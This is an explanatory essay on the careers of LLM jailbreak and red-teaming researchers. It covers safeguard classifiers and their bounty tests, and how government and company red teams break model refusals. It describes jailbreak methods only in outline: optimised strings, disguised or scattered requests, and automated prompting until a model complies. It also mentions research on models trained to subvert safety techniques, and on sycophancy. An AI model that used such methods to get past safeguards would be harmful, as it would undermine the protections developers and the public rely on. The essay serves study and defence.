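# Where language model jailbreak and red-teaming researchers went after 2023

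## Attack research on language models, and the prediction that it would lead people into alignment

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a huge amount of text to continue whatever text they receive. Before releasing a model, developers give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a bomb. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do something this training should have made it refuse. In 2023 a group of researchers became known for showing how easily models could be jailbroken. Their later careers help test an older hope in AI safety, that people who study attacks on AI systems would go on to study the problem of systems that pursue goals nobody gave them.

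The term "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, whose owners jailbreak the operating system to reach extra features. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando treats refusal as a security feature of the model and a jailbreak as a way to test it. The comparison fits because the hazardous knowledge remains in the model after safety training, and refusal blocks access to it. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose that presents a harmful task as fiction. Others are strings of text that an optimisation program finds, and a string that works on one model can work on others.

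In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in something the model reads on a user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. The user, who is the attacker in a jailbreak, is the victim here. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, a talk for the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, described a case in which text on a web page led ChatGPT to leak a password. A few months earlier, in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), researchers at FAR.AI had warned that assistants with access to email accounts and shared files would bring a new class of such vulnerabilities.

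Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to find its failures before others do. The term describes the purpose of an attack rather than its technique, since criminals can use the same jailbreaks and prompt injections as red teamers.

### From altered images to chatbots

The field's habits came from research on image recognition. Goodfellow (2018) took credit for the term "adversarial examples", meaning inputs an attacker designs to make a model err, while acknowledging that researchers had never agreed on a standard definition. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who has broken many published defences, gave an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. A classifier correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly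 see, it labels the picture guacamole with 99% confidence.

An attacker can find such a change with little more than the methods used to train the classifier. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the picture to increase the loss. For a picture x with correct label y, the attacker looks for the alteration δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible while keeping the size of δ below a small limit ε. As Carlini put it, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The limit ε also let researchers score a model by the share of test images it still got right when the attacker could use any alteration smaller than ε.

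Over nine thousand papers followed in ten years, by Carlini's count, but progress was very limited. In 2020, the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, seemed to be climbing in a straight line, but it then levelled off. Even defences that had passed peer review could be very easy to break. One, from a top computer security conference, had 92% accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy under attack dropped to 5% when Carlini changed a single character in the code.

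Chatbots gave these researchers a new target, since chatbots are trained to refuse requests just as classifiers are trained to assign labels. In 2023, one team optimised strings against Llama 2, a model from Meta, and then tried them on other models. The strings produced harmful behaviour from GPT-4 on 46.9% of attempts and from Claude 2 on 2.1%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research. Other teams used one language model to write jailbreaks for another.

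The objective used in attacks on image classifiers did not carry over cleanly to language models. "Call this picture a cat" is precise, but Carlini could think of no mathematical function that equals one whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and zero otherwise. Text is also made of discrete units, so an attacker cannot change it by tiny amounts, as they can with a pixel. Carlini acknowledged that this might make defence easier, because a page of text can be altered in far fewer ways than a photograph. But it makes defences much harder to evaluate. Carlini needed two days to find out whether an image defence worked, and did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model.

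### Misuse and misalignment

Jailbreaking is mainly a problem of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaviour that its developers and users did not intend, requires no attacker. The fifth post of the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, similarly distinguishes alignment, which reduces hazards from the model's own wrong goals, from robustness, which reduces vulnerability to hazards from anywhere else. Better refusals may stop someone from using a model to plan a poisoning, but they don't prevent a model from misleading its overseers of its own accord.

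The case for treating attack research as alignment research depends heavily on one technical overlap between the two problems. Most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on a second, helper system. A common helper is a reward model, a network that has learned from human ratings to score answers, and the main system is trained to get high scores from it. If the reward model wrongly gives high scores to some bad answers, training pushes the main system towards them, much as an attacker would search for them, even though nobody wants that result. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) examines this problem. It subjectively rates the risk of exploitation as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which AI helps people supervise other AI, and as low to medium for models that only imitate human demonstrations.

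FAR.AI's researchers had evidence from Go that more capable systems may not outgrow their vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They trained an adversary with less than 14% of the computing power used to train the Go program KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97% of the time. They estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved.

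Carlini gave alignment researchers a different reason to care about attackers, which is that an attacker helps estimate a model's true worst case. If someone deliberately trying cannot make a model deceive its user, the model will not do so by chance. This argument holds for accidents but is less reassuring about a model that looks for ways around its overseers, because that model is itself the adversary and may find some that the human testers missed.

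### The bridge argument

The hope that attack research would lead people into alignment can be reconstructed as an argument in three steps. First, attack research gives mainstream machine-learning researchers a concrete problem with a score, so they take it up without needing to share anyone's fears about advanced AI. Second, they learn from the work that trained behaviour can fail badly in the worst case. Third, because of what they learned, some of them turn to misalignment. The steps come from different writers, who support some better than others.

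Of the reasons to expect this move, the appeal of a concrete problem is the best documented. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) recommended the topic as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term, and closed by inviting machine-learning researchers to get involved. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) described four problems they considered ready for research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety" (hazards around a system's deployment). They wanted the safety research community to grow because early work is easier than repairing a finished design. In making that argument, they did not predict that people would move from robustness to alignment, and they gave each of the four problems its own research directions.

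In the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that the 2021 paper was for an academic audience, much of which "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", the risk of a catastrophe that ends or permanently cripples humanity's future. The post covers many of the same areas but is open about existential risk as the motive. In a single line, it lists "safety community building efforts and improving safety culture" among the things that work on adversarial robustness helps. This is the closest any of these writers comes to the full bridge argument, but they do not explain there how the community gets built or where its new members end up.

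The same post also describes safety researchers moving into attack research. Research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, was not commonly associated with safety, and the post presents it as a way for safety researchers to gain career capital. Someone who publishes on both attacks and misalignment may therefore have started with misalignment.

Some AI safety funding went to research on adversarial robustness. Good Ventures, the partner foundation of Open Philanthropy, records that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $330,000 over three years for Zico Kolter's research at Carnegie Mellon University. Good Ventures also lists $1.43 million for Aleksander Madry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Open Philanthropy lists $330,792 for early-career work by Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford. All three grant descriptions give the purpose as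 "adversarial robustness as a means to improve AI safety". A funder could support this work for its results alone, so the grants are weak evidence that anyone was paying to draw researchers into alignment.

Several writers state the lesson about worst cases outright. OpenAI pointed out in 2017 that even simple algorithms already behaved in ways their designers did not intend, and presented this as a way to start on the harder question of how to control systems much more intelligent than people. Stanislav Fort (2024), in *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision*, called the image problem "a baby version of general AI alignment". Rando sees jailbreaks as helping to measure a broader control problem, which is how well developers can make models behave as they want. These claims are about what the research shows, and they don't establish whether the people who do it absorb the lesson and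 care about it.

The remaining step, the move into work on misalignment itself, is an inference. Rando comes near it by urging researchers to leave jailbreaks for harder problems and pointing them to a long published agenda of such problems, but this is advice to colleagues, not a record of what they did. Carlini's example counts against it. In *Why I attack*, Carlini writes that he studies attacks because he enjoys it, "motivated by solving puzzles", and that he has no fundamental drive to do good. The argument starts with gifted researchers like this, who come for the puzzle. Yet after a decade of studying attacks, Carlini introduced himself to the alignment audience as "a computer security person" and probably one of the least knowledgeable people about alignment in the room. Some of that is modesty, but he spoke as an outsider giving a warning, even though he had co-written the 2021 paper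 that had alignment as one of its four headings.

The warning also suggests that alignment researchers can learn from attack research without any attack researcher changing fields. Carlini told the audience to make sure the whole adversarial-example problem was not part of the problem they chose, "because if it is, you're going to lose." If attack research influences alignment mainly through such lessons, it has been useful to alignment, but the prediction that it would lead people into the field is still wrong.

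### Objections, and what they do to the prediction

Some alignment researchers were tired of hearing the case for robustness. One complained on a forum about whole rooms of conference posters on small variations of the ε-limited attack, nearly all claiming, almost always wrongly, to help AI safety or alignment. The commenter also argued that training a model on the errors developers can see leaves the errors they can't see, and that the model's improved behaviour may hide them. The commenter still accepted that such training had some place in a broad toolkit.

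In the discussion under *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse*, its author told critics that robustness need not be the best use of any particular person's time, but should count as a useful direction in safety research, at perhaps 5% or 10% of what safety-focused researchers produce. The author expected the field to reach some 10,000 people later in the decade and worried that its favourite topics could not absorb them all. This argument about room for newcomers is different from the bridge argument that attack research would lead people into alignment. A topic that absorbs newcomers well may keep them, and on the author's view they would already be doing safety research and would have no need to move.

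Another participant doubted that preventing misuse required much better robustness. A company that serves its model over the internet can remove dangerous biology from the training data and check the identity of customers who need a version with that knowledge. The proposal depends on a bioterrorist needing to ask hundreds or thousands of questions, enough to leave a trail. The participant conceded that a model whose few best answers were dangerous would be a harder case. If companies prevent misuse mainly through measures around the model, they will want attack researchers to test those measures, so those researchers will be working on misuse.

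Some researchers also questioned whether the field needed more people. In 2023, FAR.AI's researchers judged that adversarial robustness had "low neglectedness" and had made only modest progress, and they were more excited about alignment methods that tolerate vulnerable components. Advocates of robustness research largely agreed that it was not neglected. The fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post rates robustness three out of three for importance, two for tractability and one for neglectedness. But both sources held that existing work was concentrated on the wrong problems. Hendrycks and a co-author noted that academics seldom studied large systems, because they lacked computing power, and that attacks of unknown form had received little attention. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR.AI's researchers saw comparatively little work on the capable, general systems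 that matter most for alignment. The nonprofit later studied language models itself.

Crowding is a good reason for a worried student to choose another topic, but it weakens the bridge argument less, because a crowded field has more researchers who could move into alignment. But since the field has produced thousands of papers, a handful of researchers making that move would be weak evidence for the argument.

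Rando's 2025 post weakens the argument more, because it concerns the score that was supposed to attract people. Jailbreak research, Rando writes, has become "a new sort of ImageNet competition", after the image-recognition contest in which teams competed to improve one number. A typical paper alters an attack that already works and reports a success rate a few points higher. Yet researchers who want to test a model's robustness still use GCG, the original optimised-string attack of 2023, rather than its slightly improved successors. Rando contrasts this with the history of buffer overflows, a classic flaw in ordinary software. After the first famous account of how to exploit them, security researchers made lasting contributions by finding new kinds of exploit and building real defences, and did not write hundreds of papers on further overflows.

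*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the previous decade's wasted effort to a similar cause, the pursuit of target metrics without rigorous evaluation. Hendrycks and colleagues had warned in 2021 against focusing too heavily on any one simplified version of the problem. A measurable score can therefore attract researchers to a problem and then keep them working on the score. A doctoral student who can publish by raising an attack's score by five points has little professional reason to ask why the model had to be trained to refuse.

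According to Rando, colleagues replied that even incremental jailbreak papers enlarge the research community and build knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. Rando largely agrees, but says researchers should prefer more promising problems where they can. Other colleagues objected that systems are becoming more robust in practice. Rando accepts this, but attributes most of the gain to closed products with many protective components and maintains that worst-case robustness is unsolved. The exchange does not settle the matter, since both sides would expect a larger community of people who write jailbreak papers but disagree about what those people do next.

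### Turning the argument into a test

The bridge argument is that "some" attack researchers go on to work on misalignment. As worded, it is almost impossible to refute, because a single researcher who did so would make it true. A useful test has to specify who counts as an attack researcher, what counts as a move and how many moves would be notable.

An attack researcher here is someone whose published work from 2022 to 2024 was largely on jailbreaks, prompt injection or red teaming of language models. A strict shift is a move from attack research to research mainly on misalignment, by someone with no earlier misalignment work or stated concern about misalignment. A broad shift has the same starting point but requires only at least one substantial piece of misalignment research afterwards, so every strict shift is also a broad one. The condition about earlier concern decides most cases. It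 excludes people who already worried about misaligned AI and took up attacks as a respectable way to work on it, as *Pragmatic AI Safety* recommended.

| Career | Strict shift | Broad shift |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak papers with no earlier concern, then research mostly on models that deceive their overseers | Yes | Yes |
| The same start, then a job building misuse filters, with one substantial paper on deceptive models | No | Yes |
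| The same start, then work only on refusals, misuse filters and monitoring for misuse | No | No |
| The same start, then interpretability research on why jailbreaks work | No | No |
| Published concern about misaligned AI, then jailbreak papers, then research on deceptive models | No | No |

Interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by its internal workings, is hard to classify. It counts here as alignment work when researchers use it to study behaviour that the model shows without an attacker, but not when they use it to explain or block attacks. Searching for the word "alignment" would wrongly identify many researchers as having moved into the field, because people also use the word when discussing attacks. When Carlini speaks of models that "look like they're aligned", the example is a chatbot that refuses a harmful question until someone rephrases it. Schwinn and colleagues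 put "alignment" in the title of a paper on robustness to attack.

Strict shifts would support the prediction if they were common among attack researchers who began with no concern about misalignment, and more common than among machine-learning researchers of similar age and standing who had worked on something else. The comparison is needed because stronger models or a hiring boom could have drawn both groups toward alignment. Many broad shifts and few strict ones would partly support the prediction, because attack work would have widened people's interests without changing their field. The evidence would count against the prediction if most attack researchers stayed with attacks or moved into safeguards, and those who did work on misalignment had already cared about it.

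The prediction should be more likely to hold for language models than for image classifiers. Jailbreaks defeat refusals, which come from training meant to make a model behave as its developers want, so jailbreak research is much closer to the problem of misalignment than research on making a classifier label a cat as guacamole. If few jailbreak researchers moved into alignment, it would be hard to expect many image researchers to do so.

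A count based on papers will also include people as converts if they had worried about misaligned AI for years before publishing on it. It will miss anyone who takes up misalignment inside a company that publishes little.

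## Safeguards and security teams at frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, employ people to attack those models and to build defences against the attacks. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced its Safeguards Research Team on its Alignment Science blog. The announcement followed the release of Constitutional Classifiers, a system that monitors conversations with Claude and cuts off dangerous ones. Mrinank Sharma led the team, and the other founding members were Scott Goodfriend, Erik Jones, Taesung Lee, Euan Ong, Alwin Peng, Ted Sumers, Meg Tong, Jerry Wei and Giulio Zhou. All of them except Jones had co-written the paper on the classifiers, so the team came largely from an existing project.

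Anthropic asked the team to work on jailbreak robustness, automated red teaming (using programs to find attacks) and monitoring "both for model misuse and misalignment". The team would work closely with the company's much broader Safeguards organisation, which builds deployment infrastructure and maintains the rules for users. A jailbreak researcher who joined could therefore move to misalignment work without changing jobs, and people outside the company might not know.

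Two of the founders, Sharma and Tong, had moved in the opposite direction from the one the bridge argument predicts. Before working on the classifiers, they led a 2023 paper on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy needs no attacker, so it falls under misalignment, and neither researcher could count as a strict or a broad shift.

### How the classifiers work

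A classifier of this kind is a second language model that reads a conversation and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read what the user writes and another to read what Claude writes back. They started from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects written in ordinary English. The list for chemical weapons permits explaining high-school chemistry but not purifying restricted chemicals. A model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions and answers on every subject in the list, and the researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

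The output classifier works while Claude is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. For an answer of T tokens with a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, training minimises

λ · L_text + Σ L(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T,

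where p_t is the estimate after t tokens and L is again the loss. The L_text term, weighted by λ, keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text. Since the system cannot take back a decision to stop, one version sets p_t to the highest estimate reached so far.

The team mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. A person without scientific training who wanted to build a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one, so a trick that worked only occasionally would be of limited use. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programs, which pay people for finding flaws. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological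 or nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to show that someone had, but the researchers traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

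The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later, more practical version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for Claude alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a bug bounty on these first classifiers turned up one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest published version. The researchers first attacked the old design and found that an attacker could scatter a request through harmless-looking material, or have Claude answer in terms that made sense only when read with the question. These disguises also reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks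 worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduced accuracy even less.

Their main fix was an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the question. It was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they put a linear probe, which needs much less, in front of it. The probe turns the activations h, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, into a probability using σ(w·h + b), where training sets w and b, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute h anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute. In the final system, it runs on every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

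| System | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per thousand attempts | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

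A high-risk flaw is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The only one found in the final system took 30 hours to find, and nobody got all eight answers in 1,736 hours of attempts. The savings in computing are well established, but the gain in robustness is harder to judge from so few flaws. In 198,000 attempts, the earlier design's rate would have produced three or four flaws and the third system's rate one or two, so finding only one may be partly luck. Stronger attackers than the bounty hunters were also available. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

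The paper's list of contributions suggests that an attack researcher who joins such a team works mostly with people who build defences. Of its 29 authors, two carried out red teaming and another supported the programme. Most of the others built classifiers, probes or the infrastructure that runs them. Much of the attacking was done by outsiders, namely HackerOne's participants, British and American government institutes and FAR.AI.

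### Fable 5 and the cost of one jailbreak

The stakes of this work rose sharply in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government applied export controls on June 12 to the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls.

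A jailbreak had prompted the order. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a new classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, and the company classed this jailbreak as potentially narrow. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, relayed an Axios report that three Anthropic staff were meeting the Commerce Department in Washington: Dave Orr, the head of Safeguards; Logan Graham, who leads the Frontier Red Team; and Nicholas Carlini.

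The dispute showed that there was no agreed way to tell governments how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic then published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much effort a working attack requires, and how easily someone could learn the technique. The company had set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. They also block penetration testing and red teaming, which are routine work for security professionals, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts.

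Safeguards now also delay new models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough. A company in that position has strong reasons to hire people who know how to break classifiers and to keep them working on misuse.

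Anthropic may not need researchers to search for jailbreaks by hand for much longer. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of automating the search for holes in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers well enough to match the combined findings of all its bounty participants. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, after a comparison using its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison paired each of eight bounty challenges with three generations of classifier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other. The system needed one or two days, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

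### Where the teams sit

Anthropic's job advertisements suggest that a team's name is an unreliable guide to whether its staff work on misuse or misalignment. In a 2025 advertisement, preserved as The Rundown AI's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Safeguards*, the company described the Safeguards Research Team as "part of the Alignment Science team". Of the five papers it listed as examples of the work, four concerned jailbreaks and the fifth concerned how to use models that might be working against their operators. The sample projects also included both tools for evaluating jailbreaks and experiments in which researchers train a model to subvert the company's safety techniques and see how well it does.

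Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025, updated August 2026) advertises a job in a different group, the Safeguards ML team, at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It seeks people who are "worried about misuse risks of AI systems" to build misuse classifiers, look for coordinated cyberattacks, defend agents against prompt injection and research automated red teaming. The duties do not include work on misalignment. Experience with attack research or probes is an advantage.

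A researcher could thus have "Safeguards" in a job title and "Alignment Science" on the organisation chart, and work on jailbreaks, deceptive models or both. Methods are no better a guide to whether work is safeguards or alignment. The linear probe came out of research on the inner workings of models, but Cunningham and colleagues used it to detect people asking about weapons, which is safeguards work by the test set out earlier.

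Orr's recruiting prompted an argument about whether the difference matters. Soon after Orr left Google DeepMind to run Safeguards, a forum post appeared titled *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*. It was aimed at people with a strong machine-learning background, with no safety experience required. This applied the first step of the bridge argument to hiring, since a recruit could come for the hard modelling problem and learn about safety later.

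One commenter thought most people able to do the job could do something better. The commenter argued that misuse through Anthropic's own service was a smaller danger than misalignment and closer to being solved, and that preventing it did nothing about models that anyone can download or steal. Orr agreed that alignment was extremely important, but replied that Anthropic's example had influenced Orr's own work at Google DeepMind, so good safeguards at one company could improve those at others. Another commenter said the main reason to work on safeguards was that the methods, and perhaps the politics, might carry over to misalignment. This commenter thought that someone who set out to make them carry over might do as much good on safeguards as on the alignment team, but that anyone else worried about misalignment should by default work on it directly.

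There is some support for the idea that methods for catching misuse carry over to misaligned models. Sharma and colleagues expected that a new constitution could adapt their classifiers to threats from such models, and monitoring for either problem means reading huge numbers of conversations for signs of trouble. But a tool that works against a malicious user may depend on the model's cooperation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude judge the safety of each conversation immediately after it responds. With Claude Fable 5 and a 1% false alarm rate, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. It would be a much weaker check on a model that was trying to deceive its developers,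 because it relies on the model's own assessment.

Jones, the one founding member who had not worked on the original classifiers, is an author of that paper. So is Carlini.

### Carlini's move to Anthropic

Carlini left Google in March 2025 after seven years. He had joined Google Brain in 2018, straight from his doctorate, and considered it by far the best place to do open research. Google later merged the laboratory into DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) complained that getting papers approved had become considerably harder and that he had managed to publish only because he was willing to "just force my way through". He believed that machine learning security research should be open by default and that papers should be written for scientists, without promotional language or legal caution. He blamed DeepMind's leadership and praised his colleagues and immediate managers, but he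 kept the details of his complaints private, so the public account is general and one-sided.

He spent several months choosing what to do next. He considered starting a security nonprofit, and had several possible funders and much of the logistics worked out. He also briefly considered applying for a university post. He chose Anthropic mainly because his research concerned the security of large models, and at a company that trains them he could influence their design before release. He also thought he was better at doing technical work than at advising others. If the job went badly, he could quit after two months, whereas a nonprofit or a faculty post would deserve two or three years of commitment.

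Before deciding whether to join Anthropic, Carlini talked for well over twenty hours with people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. He came away fairly confident that they believed safety research should be published, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. He acknowledged that he had received assurances other people might not get. He did not trust the company completely, and he promised to stay for one year.

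Carlini moved to continue his research on adversarial machine learning, and his reasons did not involve misalignment. He chose the employer that seemed most likely to let him do the research and to act on the results. He wrote at the time that he did not expect fully general AI within two or three years, though with large error bars, and his view of AI risk later changed. For the prediction under test, the move counts as a change of employer within the same field.

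Between 2023 and 2026, he moved from looking for inputs that would break language models to using the models to break other software. In Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), he discussed how Claude Opus 4.6 could find and exploit vulnerabilities in popular open-source programs. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* describes his job as stress-testing models to see whether hackers could use them for espionage, theft or sabotage. In February 2026 he tested an early version of Mythos, and the results staggered him. When Anthropic announced the model, it gave access only to a restricted group of partners for security work.

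The same month, he had a team of Claude agents work in parallel on a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might produce early in a project. He also thought some of the design was aimed more at passing tests than at solving the general problem. Willison noted that the project demonstrated what the new Opus 4.6 could do. The project was not attack research, but understanding what a hacker could get from a team of agents requires knowing what such a team can build.

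The paper on self-assessment appeared in October 2026, so Carlini stayed past the promised year. His interests also seem to have widened. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*, his mentor entry in a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists red teaming, scheming and deception, control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to) and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). Most of these subjects are misalignment research. However, offering to supervise a subject is weaker evidence than publishing on it, and showing a broad shift would take a substantial piece of research. The entry's heading places Carlini at Anthropic, but its biography still places him at Google DeepMind.

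### OpenAI, xAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta

There is less public evidence about the other developers. UMass Amherst (2025) lists the speakers at its spring seminar on AI security and privacy with their employers, including Xiangyu Qi at OpenAI and Norman Mu at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Qi spoke about how shallow safety training can be. The training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so an attacker who gets the model past its opening refusal can often get the rest. Mu spoke about how reliably models follow the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. Both talks were about robustness, and neither suggests that working at a developer had shifted the speaker's research towards misalignment.

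Milad Nasr is listed under Google, and Sahar Abdelnabi, who spoke about securing networks of AI agents, under Microsoft. Six of the twelve named speakers worked for companies. The other six, including Javier Rando, who later joined Anthropic, were at universities or research institutes. Because the seminar was about security, the list would miss anyone who had already left the subject. A well-known researcher in this field can take a job for one year at a time. The affiliations date from early 2025, so Qi, Mu, Nasr and Abdelnabi may have had different employers by the end of 2026.

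Meta has published more about prompt injection than about the people working on it. In 2025 the company proposed an "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent should do no more than two of the following without human supervision: read untrusted text, have access to private data, and be able to change things or send messages to the outside world. This is standard security engineering, in which designers assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage they can do.

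Hiring a well-known attack researcher does not guarantee a well-defended product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions, measuring the cost of jailbreaking each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300. The comparison does not measure the quality of Mu's or Nasr's work, since they may not have worked on those safeguards, but it suggests that the safeguards a company chooses to deploy matter more than whom it has hired.

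OpenAI, like Anthropic, now treats misuse and misalignment together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, puts protection against both under one heading for models in public use. For models that only its staff use, it emphasises testing alignment and monitoring behaviour. Attack researchers at either company therefore work close to people who study misalignment, whether or not they study it themselves.

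### Leaving

Sharma wrote most of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which appeared in January 2026, and resigned on February 9. In the resignation letter, as Business Today reported it, Sharma warned that the world was in peril from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. Sharma described repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions, and wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". One of Sharma's last projects there concerned how AI assistants might make their users "less human", a harm that, unlike a jailbreak, can happen without an attacker.

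News outlets treated the letter as a judgment on the company. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connected it to Anthropic's growing commercial ambitions, and NDTV relayed speculation that compromises on safety had prompted the resignation. The passages they quote are good evidence that the head of the team was unhappy about how values fared inside the company. But they don't mention a safeguard that Anthropic weakened or a test that it skipped, so readers can infer little from them about the state of its classifiers.

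In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made a general case for leaving in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His argument contradicts Carlini's main reason for joining Anthropic, which was that he could do the most good at a company that trains large models.

Safeguards researchers would give up more than most by following it. A probe needs the model's activations, and Cunningham and colleagues measured their new system's refusal rate by running it on a month of real traffic. Outsiders can do such work only if a company gives them access. Anthropic has started to do so on a small scale. Johnson reported in November that the company had embedded evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models.

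## Government AI safety and security institutes

Governments also hire red-teaming researchers. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test models before companies release them, try to get past the safeguards, and advise officials and developers on what they find. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* calls it the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security.

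UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and let experts transfer between the two institutes. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before deployment. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

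### Breaking safeguards for the government

Attack researchers at UK AISI work mostly in its Red Team, which Xander Davies leads. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times feature, describes a test in which a model refused a dangerous request, so the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team had also recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

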